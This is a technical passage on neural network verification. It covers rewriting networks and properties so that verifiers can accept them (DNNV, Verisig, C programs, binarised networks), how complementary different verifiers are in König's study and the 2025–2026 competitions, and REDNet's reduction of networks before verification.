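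W′ = γW/√(σ² + ε) and b′ = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

For example, suppose a neuron has W = 2 and b = 1 and is followed by a normalisation with μ = 3, √(σ² + ε) = 2, γ = 6 and β = 5. The formulas give W′ = 6 and b′ = −1. At x = 2, the original neuron computes z = 5, which the normalisation turns into 6 × (5 − 3)/2 + 5 = 11. The folded layer also gives 6 × 2 − 1 = 11. Because the folded network has no separate normalisation step, a verifier that doesn't support normalisation can read it.

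Folding works because the constants don't depend on the input. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes a new mean and variance for each input and divides by a quantity that varies with the input, so no weighted sum can reproduce it.

DNNV, Shriver and colleagues' tool, applies this folding automatically along with six other simplifications, such as deleting operations that do nothing and merging consecutive layers that have no activation function between them. Convolutional layers often pad an image with a border of zeros. If a normalisation comes just before the padding, the zeros are added after the normalisation has shifted the other values. Merging the two layers would shift the border as well and change the output, so DNNV merges a normalisation with the convolution after it only when the convolution has no padding.

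Activation functions can often be rewritten in terms of ReLUs. The larger of two numbers is

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y.

If x is larger, the ReLU adds the difference x − y; otherwise it adds zero. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, is a chain of such steps. For a patch of four values, the first stage finds the larger value in each of two pairs, and the second finds the larger of those two results, which takes three ReLUs in total.

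The same approach works for any continuous function made of straight pieces:

| Operation | Exact replacement |
|---|---|
| Larger of x and y | ReLU(x − y) + y |
| Smaller of x and y | y − ReLU(y − x) |
| Leaky ReLU (slope a for negative inputs) | ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(−x) |
| Clipping x to the range 0 to 1 | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) |
| Carrying x past a ReLU layer | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softmax, squaring | none, because they are curved |
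| Sign (−1 or 1) | none, because it jumps |

The rewrite in the row on carrying a value can remove skip connections. Two extra neurons carry the value x through the layer that the connection skipped, and the next layer reconstructs x from them. REDNet, a tool that shrinks networks before verification, also turns residual networks into sequential ones.

### Rewriting properties

A property can also become part of the network. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier whose user wants to prove that whenever the network classifies an image as a coat, it scores "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". MIPVerify could not accept this property because it isn't a robustness property.

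DNNV starts from the violation. Suppose for simplicity that there are only three classes, with scores c for coat, p for pullover and s for sneaker. The property fails if c is the highest score and p is below s:

p − c ≤ 0, s − c ≤ 0 and p − s < 0.

DNNV replaces the strict inequality with p − s ≤ −δ for a tiny δ. It then adds one ReLU for each condition and sums them:

v = ReLU(p − c) + ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(p − s + δ).

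Each term is zero if its condition holds and positive if it doesn't, so v is zero exactly when the property fails. Scores of c = 5, p = 1 and s = 3 give v = 0, which is a violation. Swapping p and s gives v = 2 + δ. DNNV adds a second output that is always 0. The extended network has two "classes", and the original property holds if the first always outscores the second. This is a robustness property, which MIPVerify accepts.

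When a property can fail in several ways, DNNV creates a separate problem for each. Local robustness with ten classes can become nine problems, because any of the other nine classes might score at least as high as the original one. Proving the property requires proving all nine, but a counterexample to any one of them refutes it. Agate uses a similar transformation but combines all the cases into one network.

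DNNV chooses δ so that the new limit is the largest number below the old one that the computer can represent. Real numbers still lie between the two limits, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, so a violation could in principle fall there. The rewriting is therefore not quite exact for most verifiers, because they reason about real numbers.

Extra layers at the front of a network can describe the allowed inputs. In the brightness example, the new network's only input is the amount of brightening d, and its first layer adds d to every pixel of the original image. The diagonal line in the space of images becomes a range for d, so a verifier that accepts only boxes can handle it. The problem also has one input instead of thousands, which suits methods that split the input region.

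In a competition benchmark on distorted handwritten digits, the Marabou team put a second neural network before the classifier. This network takes an image and a few numbers that describe a slant, and it produces the slanted image. A proof then covers every image this network can produce from inputs in the given range. How well these images match real slanted handwriting depends on how well the network learned to slant.

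### How far DNNV extended existing verifiers

Shriver and colleagues tested how much such rewriting helps. They collected 19 benchmarks that developers had used to evaluate 13 verifiers and checked whether each verifier could run on each benchmark, first on its own and then through DNNV. They excluded 24 of the 247 combinations because the networks contained activation functions that the verifier could not support even after rewriting, leaving 223.

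| | Without DNNV | With DNNV |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 verifiers (of 223 combinations) | 68 (30%) | 166 (74%) |
| Planet (of 19 benchmarks) | 5 | 16 |
| nnenum (of 19 benchmarks) | 1 | 13 |

Much of this gain came from translating file formats, which the later adoption of ONNX and VNN-LIB has made less necessary. The study doesn't separate the effect of translation from that of simplifying networks or rewriting properties. It also measured only whether a verifier could run, so one that accepted all 19 benchmarks but timed out on every problem would have had a perfect score.

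Rewriting did not make the remaining 57 combinations work. Reluplex did not support convolutional layers, and DNNV did not convert them, although a convolution is a weighted sum and could in principle be rewritten as a fully connected layer. One benchmark, about collisions between simulated vehicles, used a network that applied max pooling to a plain list of numbers. ONNX could not represent this operation, so DNNV could not load the network. Other researchers had already rewritten the maximum by hand as layers of ReLUs, which let Marabou and a generalised version of Reluplex run on the network.

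MIPVerify also lost support for residual networks when run through DNNV. Its developers had evaluated it on one, but the public version that DNNV called could not read them.

Adding verifiers to DNNV took little code. About 2,000 of its 8,400 lines connected it to the 13 verifiers. Planet needed 437 lines, while two related tools that use Planet's format needed only 89. DNNV also runs the original network on every counterexample that a verifier returns. This catches translation errors that cause false alarms, but not those that cause false proofs.

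### Networks altered to fit the competition

Benchmark authors often do this kind of rewriting by hand before they submit a network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark from Stony Brook University, concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its authors had approximated the controller by a set of simple linear formulas and wanted to prove that the two never differ by more than a given margin. For input x and output y, the property is

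Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u,

where A and b define the linear formula and l and u are the margins. This condition compares the output with the input, and the authors report that the VNN-LIB format of the time did not allow it. They added a skip connection that copies the input to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer for the formula. Such a layer can compute the difference y − (Ax + b), which only has to stay between l and u. The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 permits the original comparison, so new benchmarks of this kind should not need the detour.

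The ml4acopf benchmark needed a larger addition. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid at the lowest cost, and the verifier must prove that the predictions nearly satisfy the grid's physical constraints, which involve squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB could not express trigonometric functions, so the benchmark appends layers that compute how much a prediction violates each constraint. The verifier then only has to prove that these violations stay small.

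The prediction network contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, which Bright or nnenum could read. The appended layers contain sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, so tools limited to ReLUs can't handle the benchmark. Moving the property into the network satisfied the format, but verifiers still had to handle the same difficult functions. Version 2.0 has no sine or cosine either, so it doesn't remove this obstacle.

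Two-level lattice networks are a third case. They naturally have many parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the benchmark's author, James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, stacked the paths into ordinary layers. Most of the possible connections between paths don't exist, so the stacked layers give them a weight of zero. These zeros help explain how a network with only two inputs can have up to 67 million parameters.

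In other benchmarks, the authors changed what the network computes:

- NN4Sys includes networks that locate records in a database. The original design uses a first network to choose which of several others should answer, but verifiers could not handle this switch. The authors trained one larger network instead.
- The vision transformers have very few layers and use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation.
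- LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a drone's controller. Its authors trained a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's physics, so that the problem contains no other nonlinear functions.

A proof about one of these networks doesn't automatically apply to the system it is based on. For the drone, a proof of stability holds for the approximate physics, and extending it to the real equations would require a bound on the approximation error. R4V automates a related kind of replacement by training a simpler network to imitate the original.

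### How an exact rewriting can loosen bounds

Even when two networks compute exactly the same function, a verifier may get different bounds for them. Let x and y both lie between 0 and 1. A verifier with a rule for the maximum knows at once that max(x, y) is at most 1. With the rewritten form, interval arithmetic goes as follows:

1. The difference x − y lies in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU(x − y) lies in [0, 1].
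3. Adding y, which lies in [0, 1], gives a result in [0, 2].

The true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives 2.

The error grows with the size of the patch. In max pooling over four values, the second stage takes two numbers in [0, 2]. Their difference lies in [−2, 2], and the result lies in [0, 4]. Every further stage doubles the upper bound, so a patch of 16 values gets a bound of 16.

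Linear bounds give a tighter limit of 1.5, as in Hjort and Rezine's example, and a split on the sign of x − y is then enough to decide the property. Interval arithmetic can't use this split, because it would still add the range of x − y to the range of y and get 2. How much precision a rewriting loses therefore depends on the verifier.

Rewriting can also add many neurons. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, and its five max-pooling layers output about 1.5 million values. Each of these values is the largest of four numbers, so replacing the pooling with ReLUs would add three per value, or about 4.6 million in total. Many of them could be unstable, since it's often unclear which of two neighbouring values is larger.

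Other rewritings leave bounds equally tight or even tighten them. Batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each neuron, so folding it leaves interval bounds equally tight. Merging two linear layers can tighten them. Suppose the first layer copies x into two neurons and the second subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, propagating intervals one layer at a time gives [−1, 1]. In the merged layer, the weights cancel to 0, so the bound is exact.

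Merging layers increases the number of weights when the layer in the middle is narrow. Going from 1,000 values to 10 and back to 1,000 takes 20,000 weights in two layers but a million in one. An automatic tool that always merges could make a compact network much larger.

### Sigmoid networks as hybrid systems

If no neural network verifier fits, another option is to translate the whole problem into a different kind of model. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) does this for networks with sigmoid activations that control a physical machine. It converts the network into a hybrid system, a model in which quantities change smoothly according to differential equations and occasionally jump. Existing tools could already compute which states such a system can reach.

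The conversion relies on the fact that a sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. For a fixed input z, define g(t) = σ(tz) and let t run from 0 to 1. Then

g(0) = 1/2, g(1) = σ(z) and dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g).

For z = 2, the value starts at 0.5, rises at an initial rate of 0.5 and reaches σ(2) ≈ 0.88 at t = 1. The hybrid system lets all the neurons in a layer evolve this way for one unit of artificial time, then jumps, applies the next layer's weights and starts again. The translation is exact, and tanh works in much the same way.

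Modeling the controller and the machine as one hybrid system lets a verifier analyze them together. An ordinary verifier might prove that a car's controller never brakes too hard in a given range of situations. With a hybrid system, one can also ask whether the car ends up where it should after a hundred rounds of sensing and steering. The machine's equations don't have to be piecewise linear.

Verisig's method works for small networks. One of its two case studies was Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. A hybrid-systems tool has to enclose curved sets of states at every moment, and its errors build up with each layer and each round of control.

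Several verifiers can now bound sigmoids directly, and CORA and NNV also analyse controllers together with the machines they control. The cersyve benchmark takes the opposite approach to Verisig and builds the machine's behaviour into the network file. Its control tasks have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 of its problems in 2026. These problems are also small, with networks of only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

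### Networks as C programs

A trained network often ends up as code on a small processor, and general software verifiers can analyse such code directly. The program reads an unknown input, restricts it to the allowed region, computes the network's output and asserts the property. For the absolute-value network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, it would look roughly like this:

```
float x = any_float();
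assume(x >= -1.0f && x <= 1.0f);
float y = fmaxf(x, 0.0f) + fmaxf(-x, 0.0f);
assert(y <= 1.5f);
```

A software verifier tries to prove that the last line can never fail. Unlike most neural network verifiers, it can account for the processor's rounding. It can also find bugs that don't exist in the mathematical network, such as reading past the end of an array.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested leading software verifiers on 32 neural networks written in plain C, with 607 properties. Some of these properties concern only the mathematical functions that networks call. The verifiers struggled to give correct verdicts because they lacked full support for C's mathematical library and the larger networks were too complex for them.

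A later version of the benchmark gave similar results. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems involving networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%.

This is difficult partly because a C program hides the structure that makes neural network verification possible. A specialised tool can bound a whole layer of ReLUs at once. A tool that translates the program into logic may have to represent each multiplication as a bit-level circuit, and even a small network contains thousands of them. For now, the translation seems most useful for activation functions, single layers and very small controllers, where rounding and coding errors may matter more than scale.

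### Binarised networks as Boolean formulas

In a binarised network, weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. Such networks need little memory and run on cheap hardware. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that they also translate naturally into logic. Each activation becomes a Boolean variable that is true for 1 and false for −1.

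Take a neuron that computes the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃. The sum is positive if at least two of its three terms are 1, which means that at least two of the statements "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" must be true. As a formula:

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃).

Batch normalisation comes before the sign function, so it only changes how many of the statements have to be true. One more formula encodes the violation of the property. A SAT solver then looks for a counterexample by searching for values that make the combined Boolean formula true.

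Writing out all combinations works for three inputs but not for many. A neuron that needs at least 50 of 100 statements to be true would take about 10²⁹ clauses. Encoders therefore add variables to keep a running count, and a few thousand are enough for such a neuron.

The main gain is exactness, because the formula contains no real numbers and rounding cannot invalidate the result. SAT solvers are also among the most mature tools in automated reasoning. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles the counting constraints without translating them into clauses, and trained their networks to be easy to verify. On handwritten digits and small photographs, their system was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

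The competition's three binarised networks recognise traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. They are available as ONNX files, so a verifier with a rule for the sign function can attempt them without translating them into a Boolean formula. Two of them contain batch normalisation with real-valued constants. These two classified 96.45% and 95.28% of the German traffic sign test images correctly. The third, which is purely binary and also received the smallest images, classified 81.54% correctly.

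The Boolean translation is exact only for networks that are already binary. Rounding an ordinary network's weights to −1 and 1 produces a different network, usually a much less accurate one, so engineers have to choose a binary design before training.

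## Do different verifiers solve different problems?

Rewriting lets more verifiers attempt the same problem, but running several of them helps only if they fail on different problems, which they do to some extent. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes experiments on ReLU networks in which the other tools together added between 1% and 6% to what the best tool solved alone. In the main track of the 2025 competition, the other tools could have added at most 5% to the winner's total.

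### Measuring what a tool adds

Two verifiers are complementary if each solves problems that the other can't. Suppose that verifiers A, B and C each get 100 seconds per problem, and that they take the following times in seconds, where a dash means that the tool failed:

| Problem | A | B | C | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | – | 5 |
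| 4 | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| 5 | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Problems solved | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The virtual best is the fastest tool on each problem, picked with hindsight. Here it solves all five problems in 69 seconds, while A needs 217 seconds, including the 100 it wastes on problem 5. A user rarely knows in advance which tool will be fastest, so the virtual best is an upper limit on what any method of choosing a tool can achieve.

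The marginal contribution of a tool is the number of problems that would go unsolved without it. If s(V) is the number of problems that at least one tool in the set V solves, the marginal contribution of tool v is

s(V) − s(V without v).

This gives 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. C solves only one problem but adds as much as A, which solves four.

Marginal contribution can be misleading when tools overlap. If two tools solve exactly the same problems, both get zero, even if they solve far more than all the others. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this. It adds the tools one at a time, credits each with the problems it newly solves, and averages the credit over all possible orders. For counts of solved problems, this average can be computed without going through the orders. If k tools can solve a problem, each receives 1/k for it, because each is equally likely to come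 first. A and B share the first three problems, which gives A a value of 2.5, B 1.5 and C 1.

Both measures ignore speed when they count only solved problems. B's marginal contribution is zero, but without B the virtual best would take 125 seconds instead of 69.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König's study, first published in 2024 as a journal article with Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, applied these measures to eight complete verifiers. It used 41 networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, the researchers picked 100 images, which gave 7,900 problems in total. They tested local robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.012, about three of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

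Five of the verifiers ran on a single processor core with 3 gigabytes of memory, and three used a graphics card (GPU). Each had a one-hour limit per problem. The researchers kept the default settings, as a typical user would. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time in total.

ReLU networks accounted for 2,500 problems in each dataset:

| Hardware and images | Best tool | Solved by best tool | Solved by at least one tool | Added by the others |
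|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, digits | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 | 114 |
| CPU, photographs | Neurify | 915 | 972 | 57 |
| GPU, digits | α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 | 61 |
| GPU, photographs | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 | 32 |

A different tool led in each row. On the digits, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems of the three GPU tools, but its marginal contribution was zero because BaDNB and MN-BaB, which are also branch-and-bound verifiers, solved all the same problems between them. Its Shapley value was still the highest of the three.

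The weakest CPU tool on the digit problems, based on Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound method, solved only 358. But it was the only CPU tool to solve 23 of them, while VeriNet, the strongest, was the only one to solve 16.

The last column of the table makes combining tools look better than it is, because every tool had a full hour. König also tested pairs of tools with half an hour each. VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 digit problems, only 18 more than VeriNet solved alone in an hour. The gain was larger on the photographs, where Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 problems, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

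The differences were much larger for curved activation functions. On digit networks with tanh, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 319. On photograph networks with tanh, VeriNet solved none and α,β-CROWN solved 497. Using VeriNet for the digits and α,β-CROWN for the photographs would solve 1,053 of the 1,200 problems, compared with 816 for α,β-CROWN alone.

### Why the results differed

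Some of these differences arise because a tool can't process a network, and have little to do with how well it searches for proofs. On the photograph networks with ReLUs, errors about the network's structure or undefined errors stopped each of the five CPU tools on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 problems, even though the researchers ran these tools through DNNV, the rewriting tool. Most of Neurify's failures on the digits came from networks that take images as three-dimensional arrays, because Neurify reads only two- or four-dimensional ones. Better file handling could remove such differences, which would give users less reason to combine tools.

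Other failures reflect real limits. On the digits, nnenum mostly ran out of memory. Raising its memory from 3 to 30 gigabytes helped it solve hardly any more problems, because it then ran out of time.

The size of the input region also affected which tool did best. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine limits on the pixel change, from 0.004 to 0.04. On the digits, Marabou was far behind most of the other CPU tools for small changes but matched or beat them for large ones. This may be because larger regions loosen the bounds, which hurts the tools that depend on them most. Over all nine limits, Marabou solved 784 problems that no other CPU tool solved, the most of the five CPU tools, though VeriNet solved more in total (15,800 against Marabou's 9,457).

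On photographs, the tools mostly solved problems by finding counterexamples. Of the 2,364 ReLU problems the GPU tools solved, 2,262 had counterexamples and only 102 ended in a proof. BaDNB's large lead there is therefore weak evidence about which tool is best at proving robustness.

### The 2025 competition

The annual competition compares tools that their developers have prepared for its benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each team in 2025 chose from three cloud machines of about equal cost. The teams also voted on the benchmarks, and those that at least half the teams supported formed the regular track. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

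| Tool | Score (maximum 1,600) | Problems solved (of 2,699) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 |

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bounds with a technique from SAT solvers that learns from failed cases. SobolBox's total includes claimed proofs that are based only on sampling.

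The winner solved every problem in 12 of the 16 benchmarks. It missed 124 problems in the other four:

| Benchmark | Missed by α,β-CROWN | Best result of another tool |
|---|---|---|
| cifar100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 71 of 200 | NNV, 190 reported |
| cora (digits and photographs) | 27 of 180 | NeuralSAT, 152 |
| tinyimagenet (photographs, 200 classes) | 25 of 200 | NeuralSAT, 153 |
| metaroom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 1 of 100 | PyRAT, 100 reported |

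Even a perfect combination of all seven tools could therefore have added only 124 problems, or 4.8%, to the winner's total. PyRAT reported a proof for the missing metaroom problem, and no tool found a counterexample.

NNV's apparent contribution on cifar100 is much bigger, but it is poor evidence of complementarity. NNV reported proofs for 190 problems, including all 71 that α,β-CROWN missed. When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences in checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 proofs turned out to be wrong. Other tools had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200 properties, so NNV had reported proofs for about two thirds of the properties known to be false. Its developers state that one of its methods, meant for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

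That leaves one problem, from metaroom, that the winner missed and another tool credibly solved. The totals for each benchmark don't show whether NeuralSAT or PyRAT also proved some of the other 123. NeuralSAT could have proved fewer cifar100 properties than the winner but still proved a few that the winner didn't.

In the extended track, α,β-CROWN left 143 of 749 problems unsolved, so other tools had more room to contribute. More than half of the unsolved problems involved vision transformers, and another 49 involved networks that Relusplitter had made harder to verify. But each benchmark in this track had results from at most five of the seven tools, and α,β-CROWN was the only one to solve any of the 80 drone-stability or 45 traffic-sign problems.

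### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with Vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the number of tools had nearly doubled to thirteen.

According to Ladner and colleagues, a team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines bound propagation, star sets, mixed-integer programming and GPU-based branch and bound. Both of its developers also worked on nnenum, an older tool that relies mainly on star sets and came eleventh. Vibecheck's result shows that some of the benefit of combining verifiers can come from combining their methods in a single tool, and that an experienced team can now build one quickly.

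### Are the best tools becoming the same?

Kaulen and colleagues write that the best tools "seem to converge" on GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which uses this approach, has won the annual verifier competition every year since 2021. If the tools are converging, they should increasingly fail on the same problems, and running several of them would mostly waste computing time.

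Other evidence also suggests that the tools are converging. Four of the seven tools ran on the competition's GPU machines in 2025, and ten of thirteen did in 2026, including PyRAT, which switched between the two years. On the cora benchmark in 2025, the top four tools solved 153, 152, 148 and 143 of the 180 problems, and the top two each found 131 counterexamples. Similar counts don't prove that the tools solved the same problems, but they make large differences unlikely.

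König's analysis of the 2022 competition supports the argument in part. Among the three GPU tools, α,β-CROWN was dominant, and the other two each had a marginal contribution of zero in every category. But Marabou, which ran on a CPU and uses SMT solving, solved 36 problems on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved on either kind of hardware. α,β-CROWN solved 312 problems in this category and Marabou solved 122, but no other tool solved 15 of α,β-CROWN's 312.

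This suggests that a second tool is most useful when it works differently from the first. Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so those results can't show whether it would still add as much.

The GPU tools complemented each other much more in the study of 79 networks than in the 2022 competition. König attributes this mainly to the study's larger and more varied set of networks, since the competition used only 17 for local robustness. But developers also tuned their tools for the competition, while the study used default settings, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the networks and the tuning.

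### Specialised tools

A tool built for one kind of network might solve problems that general tools can't. FastBATLLNN handles only two-level lattice networks, whose structure allows fast specialised algorithms. James Ferlez proposed the lattice benchmark partly to compare these algorithms with general verifiers.

In König's analysis of the 2022 results, FastBATLLNN solved 32 problems. No other CPU tool solved any of them, but a GPU tool solved them too, so FastBATLLNN's marginal contribution to the full set of tools was zero. FastBATLLNN did not compete in 2025, when five of the seven tools solved all 32 problems in the lattice benchmark. A specialised tool no longer seems necessary to get an answer for lattice networks of this size.

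Tools that solve the same problems can still differ considerably in speed, so adding a second tool may give an answer sooner, though the competition stopped rewarding speed in 2025. On one ACAS Xu problem that year, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5, about six of which were startup time. On another, nnenum took 62 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.4. Both tools solved the whole benchmark, so combining them would not solve any more of its problems, but the virtual best would switch between them.

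### Tuning and the choice of benchmarks

Competition results may not hold for a user's new network, because developers know the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to them. They do have to choose settings before the organisers release the final problems. NNV's team, for example, picks a starting method for each benchmark, and PyRAT's team can select different modes. Kaulen and colleagues include reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

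Verifiers can have dozens of settings, and an expert might have solved many more of the problems in König's study with a single well-configured tool. The study therefore probably overstates how much an expert would gain from a second tool. The competition may have the opposite weakness and understate the gain for an ordinary user.

The size of α,β-CROWN's lead also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Its team proposed four of the 16 in the 2025 regular track, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. Leaving those four out would reduce its lead over NeuralSAT from 137 points to 21. This doesn't mean the team picked easy problems for its own tool, because it filtered out photographs that a simple version of its method could already verify, and 96 of the 124 problems that α,β-CROWN missed came from these four benchmarks. But on the other twelve, NeuralSAT, whose developers say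 it needs no tuning, came within 2% of α,β-CROWN's score.

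## How much time is saved by shrinking a network without changing its outputs?

A user can give a verifier a smaller network instead of adding a second verifier. Many ReLUs are stable over the inputs that a property covers, meaning they always output zero or always pass their input through unchanged. A program can remove most of these without changing the network's outputs for those inputs.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents REDNet, a tool that shrinks a network before verification without changing its outputs. Across twelve image classifiers, REDNet reduced the number of ReLUs by an average factor of 10.6, but α,β-CROWN ran only 1.52 times as fast on the reduced networks. The speedup is modest because unstable neurons cause most of the difficulty, and REDNet keeps all of them.

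### Deleting and merging neurons

REDNet first uses CROWN's linear bounds to look for stable neurons, whose ReLUs either always output zero or always pass their input through ("always-active" neurons). This quick method misses some because deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. REDNet deletes the neurons that always output zero. Always-active neurons still carry information, so REDNet merges those in the same layer.

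The paper's example has two inputs between −1 and 1, five ReLUs and two outputs. One ReLU always outputs zero. Three others, which we can call p, q and r, are always active, and the fifth, u, is unstable. Without the zero neuron, the outputs are

y₁ = −p + q + r − u and y₂ = p + q + r + u.

Since p, q and r are always active, each equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Substituting these sums gives

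−p + q + r = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and p + q + r = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7.

The outputs use only these two combinations, so two neurons can replace the three:

m₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) and m₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 7).

The sum inside m₂ lies between 3 and 11, so the ReLU doesn't change it. But x₁ − x₂ + 1 can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would cut that off at zero. REDNet therefore raises the constant from 1 to 2, which keeps the sum between 0 and 4, and subtracts the extra 1 in the next layer:

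y₁ = m₁ − u − 1 and y₂ = m₂ + u.

(The paper's text misprints the first of these as a formula for y₂.) The network now has three ReLUs instead of five.

The same method works for layers of any size. Let v be the values from the previous layer, and suppose that k always-active neurons compute ReLU(Av + s), where A holds their weights and s their constants. The next layer has n neurons and multiplies these k values by a matrix B. Because the ReLU changes nothing here,

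B·ReLU(Av + s) = (BA)v + Bs.

The product BA has only n rows, so n new neurons can do the work of the k old ones:

B·ReLU(Av + s) = I·ReLU((BA)v + c) − c + Bs.

The identity matrix I connects each new neuron to exactly one neuron in the next layer. REDNet sets c large enough to keep every new neuron active. In the example, the rows of BA are (1, −1) and (3, 1), Bs is (1, 7) and c is (2, 7).

### Why REDNet works backward

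Merging replaces k neurons with n, so it shrinks the network only if k is greater than n. Hidden layers are often about equally wide, but the output layer usually has only a few neurons, such as ten for ten classes. REDNet therefore starts with the last hidden layer and works backward, so that each layer it reaches already has a smaller layer after it.

Suppose a network has ten outputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. In each layer, 500 neurons are always zero, 480 are always active and 20 are unstable.

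| Hidden layer | Size if REDNet started at the front | Size when it starts at the back |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
| Second | 500 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Third | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Total | 1,030 | 150 |

Starting at the front, the program would find 480 active neurons followed by a layer of 500, so merging wouldn't help there. Either way, all 60 unstable neurons remain.

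### Why the result holds only in one region

The reduced network matches the original only on inputs where the stable neurons stay stable. In the paper's example, p equals x₁ + x₂ + 3, which is positive as long as both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Outside that range, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2.5, p is −0.5, and the original network's ReLU would turn it into zero. The merged neurons would still include the −0.5, making y₂ − y₁ too low by 1.

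This doesn't affect the proof, because the property covers only inputs in the region. But a second image usually needs its own reduced network. Finding the stable neurons and building the smaller network took an average of 0.14 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the network. Computing tighter bounds with α-CROWN took longer and revealed few additional stable neurons. On one network, it lowered the average size from 2,395 to 2,352 ReLUs but raised the reduction time from 1.3 to 12.1 seconds.

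Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, instead tried to remove neurons without changing the outputs for any possible input. They wanted to fit the ACAS Xu networks into the limited memory of a drone. They ran 20,000 random inputs through each of the 45 networks and listed the neurons that output only zero. They then used the verifier Marabou to try to prove that each of these 1,069 candidates always outputs zero, with a limit of four hours per query.

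Marabou proved 535 of them, refuted 15 and timed out on 519. The team could remove 4% of all neurons on average, and about 10% in the best network. The smaller networks can be used to verify any property, but the timeouts alone used more than 2,000 hours of computing, so this would be a poor way to speed up verification. The equivalence is also not quite exact, because Marabou could not express "greater than zero". The team instead checked whether the output could reach 0.01, so a neuron with a smaller positive output would pass. Changing this threshold made almost no difference to which neurons the team removed.

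### Turning residual networks into sequential ones

REDNet's merging step assumes that each layer feeds only the next one, so the tool first has to remove the skip connections from residual networks. Take a block whose input h comes from a ReLU and is therefore never negative:

y = 4·ReLU(2h − 3) + h.

REDNet widens the hidden layer so that it computes both 2h − 3 and h. The ReLU leaves h unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the first value by four and adds h. At h = 2, the original and widened versions both give 6, but the widened one has no skip connection.

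If the skipped value can be negative, REDNet shifts it to be nonnegative. For a value s between −3 and 5, the widened layer computes ReLU(s + 3) and the next layer subtracts 3. This adds one stable neuron, which the merging step can later absorb, but it works only if s stays within its bounds. Rewriting s as ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) would work for any value, but it would add two unstable neurons.

To convert a whole network, REDNet turns every linear operation, including convolutions, into a matrix and goes backward from the output. Wherever several layers feed into a sum, it does the following:

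1. It multiplies consecutive matrices together.
2. It adds matrices that read from the same layer.
3. If the sum still has more than one source, it widens a ReLU layer to carry the other values.

Each widening leaves fewer ReLU layers ahead of the next sum, so the procedure always ends. The resulting network alternates between matrices and ReLUs. REDNet cannot convert a layer that multiplies two varying values, because no fixed matrix can compute their product.

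### How much faster the verifiers ran

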